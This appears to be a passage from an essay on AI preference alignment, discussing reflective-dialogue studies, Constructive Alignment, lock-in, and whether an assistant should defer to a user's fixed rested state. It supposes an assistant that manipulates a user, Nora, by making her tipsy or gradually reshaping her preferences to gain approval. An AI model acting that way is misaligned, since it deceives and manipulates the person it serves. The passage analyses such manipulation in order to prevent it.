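In the second study, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should endanger when an accident was unavoidable.

| Method | Respectful agent | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Same approach without reflection | 59% | 53% |
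| Small neural network for each person, 30 labelled examples | 59% | 79% |
| One small neural network for everyone, 30 labelled examples per person | 48% | 77% |

The figures show how often each method predicted a participant's own judgement. Those for the first study are averages of the accuracy on respectful and on disrespectful examples, so guessing would score 50%. Reflection improved the predictions by 9 percentage points in the first study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and by 12 in the second (4 to 27). The second result is fragile because the study had only nine participants and $p = 0.05$.

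The dialogue method needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. It did best on respect, where participants disagreed so much that pooling their answers gave results no better than chance. Participants agreed more on the car dilemmas, and with 30 labelled examples even the pooled network beat the dialogue method. So reflection seems most useful when people differ and there is little data about each of them. Both may well be true when an assistant has to learn how one person weighs her friend against her savings.

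The studies don't show that the reflective state is the right reference. Participants judged the test examples after the dialogue, so the method was predicting their views after reflection. Blair and colleagues also report that the system's suggestions led some participants to revise their idea of respect. Part of the improvement may have come from the dialogue persuading people to adopt criteria that the language model could easily apply. Researchers could check this by collecting some judgements before the dialogue and others a few weeks after it.

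A delay would also help test whether people endorse what an AI infers about their reflective wishes. At 11 pm, the assistant could record what it predicts Nora would want on reflection, and researchers could ask her about it the next morning and again a month later. They would have to hide the prediction from some participants, because asking about a preference can change it. *Constructive Alignment* cites the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. If an assistant told Nora, "You would want this on reflection", she might agree partly because it had said so.

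*Constructive Alignment* reviews a randomized study in which some people gave up Facebook for a time before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported greater wellbeing. Their earlier use of the site was therefore a poor guide to how satisfied they would be without it. But the study compared having Facebook with not having it, so it can't show whether a feed ranked by what users say they want would have done better than one ranked by engagement. The paper also cites research in which recommenders made people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied overall. This also suggests that engagement and satisfaction can differ, though the satisfaction users report depends on their state when asked.

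### Values that change and parts that disagree

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that informed preferences don't settle what to do when a person's values genuinely change, an objection that better measurement would not answer. If Nora changes her mind because she has read the accounts, the change can be explained as a correction toward her informed preference. But suppose she invests, spends ten years around the restaurant, and comes to care more about its staff and regulars than about her own security. Nora now and Nora in ten years could both be calm and know all the relevant facts, including how the investment turns out, and still disagree about whether it was worth it. More information wouldn't settle their disagreement, because neither is mistaken.

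A defender of informed preferences could say that the Nora who is deciding has priority. That rule is reasonable for tonight's transfer, but it is less helpful for an assistant that will work for her throughout those ten years and whose suggestions will affect which of the two Noras she becomes.

*The self-unalignment problem* separates a person's parts from the mechanism that acts on what those parts want, and raises a difficulty within a single moment. An assistant could try to serve the mechanism by doing whatever Nora ends up asking for, but it would also affect how the mechanism works. When moving her savings meant a trip to the bank, Nora had a night and a bus ride to worry. If she can move them with a message at 11 pm, she can act on her loyalty before her caution has had time to affect the decision. The assistant has then changed the balance between her parts by being convenient,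 even if she cares about her friend and her security as much as before.

If the assistant served Nora's loyalty and her caution directly, someone would have to decide how much weight each gets, just as someone has to allocate seats in the parliament of her states. Idealization may not resolve the conflict, since the two are still tied after Nora has read the accounts. The assistant could propose the small loan, which partly satisfies both.

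*Constructive Alignment* goes further and treats preferences as partly formed in the interaction. On this view, the assistant can't first find out what Nora wants and then serve it, because its questions, reminders and defaults help to make her want things. Tools have always done this to some extent, and after making a difficult choice people often come to value the chosen option more. The paper therefore moves the question from which preferences to satisfy to how an AI may influence them. It lets the AI pursue its best estimate of the person's wellbeing, subject to constraints that include these:

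- The AI should not create too much conflict between what she wants now and her longer-term goals, commitments and values.
- At the end of the period, she should not regret how things went.
- The AI should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with what would have happened under some baseline.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.

When the AI is unsure what a user wants, it should keep her options open. For Nora, this is a reason against an irreversible transfer late at night.

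The regret constraint is similar to the final reward and has the same weakness, since tipsy Nora has no regrets at the end of the evening. The limit on influence is supposed to prevent this, but its effect depends on the number the designer picks. Suppose each hour that Nora is tipsy when she would otherwise have been rested uses one unit of influence. With a budget of one unit, an assistant that maximizes momentary satisfaction leaves her alone, because suggesting wine in the last two hours would score $-3 + 2 = -1$. With a budget of two, it waits and suggests wine in the last three hours, which scores $-3 + 2 + 2 = +1$. A small enough budget stops the wine suggestions, but it would also stop the reminders to go running.

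*Constructive Alignment* doesn't specify these numbers, the baseline, or how to measure a change in someone's preferences. It describes these as modelling decisions that reflect normative commitments, and suggests that the right baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor. A baseline without the AI suits cases where the worry is manipulation, but works badly where the person's existing path involves addiction or violence. A designer still has to decide which changes count as improvements, which means either judging how Nora ought to live or asking some version of her.

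### Why keep a fixed reference?

A fixed reference state offers some protection against the assistant that keeps Nora tipsy, though choosing one may seem naive if people's preferences change, conflict and partly come from the AI itself. When Nora starts rested, that assistant gains only because making her tipsy changes which Nora scores its suggestions. If rested Nora scores every hour, five suggestions are worth −15, even if tipsy Nora accepts them cheerfully. We seem to need a standard that the wine can't alter to call the wine manipulation.

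A fixed reference state also lets outsiders check a company's claims about its assistant. If a company says that its assistant follows what users want when rested, a researcher can ask users in the morning what they want and compare their answers with what the assistant did. A promise to serve whatever preferences emerge from the interaction is much harder to test, because almost any result could count as success.

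Carroll and colleagues give two reasons for caution about serving a person's initial preferences. One is *lock-in*. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user called Charlie, who at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging these patterns, which he would otherwise have eventually questioned. The other is that serving initial preferences may still involve changing the person. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to become one. He then hates the life, scoring it at −10 at every step, but the assistant keeps him at it because he originally wanted it.

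A designer can reduce lock-in by fixing the kind of state the assistant defers to, but not the values the person holds in that state. The assistant could always defer to Nora when she is rested and ask her again every few weeks, so that if she comes to care more about the restaurant, its target changes too. This would probably have helped the poet, who could have said on a calm morning that he wanted to stop. It may not help someone the AI has already changed. Carroll and colleagues note that retraining may only confirm the lock-in, because a person the AI has won over may ask it to continue.

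Nora is harder to manipulate in a single evening when she is rested than when she is tipsy, but an assistant that talks to her every day for years could slowly change what she wants even when she is calm and rested. The designer could keep a dated record of the answers she gives when rested, starting before she relies on the assistant. If those answers move steadily towards whatever is easiest for the assistant to provide, someone should find out why before treating the latest ones as her values.
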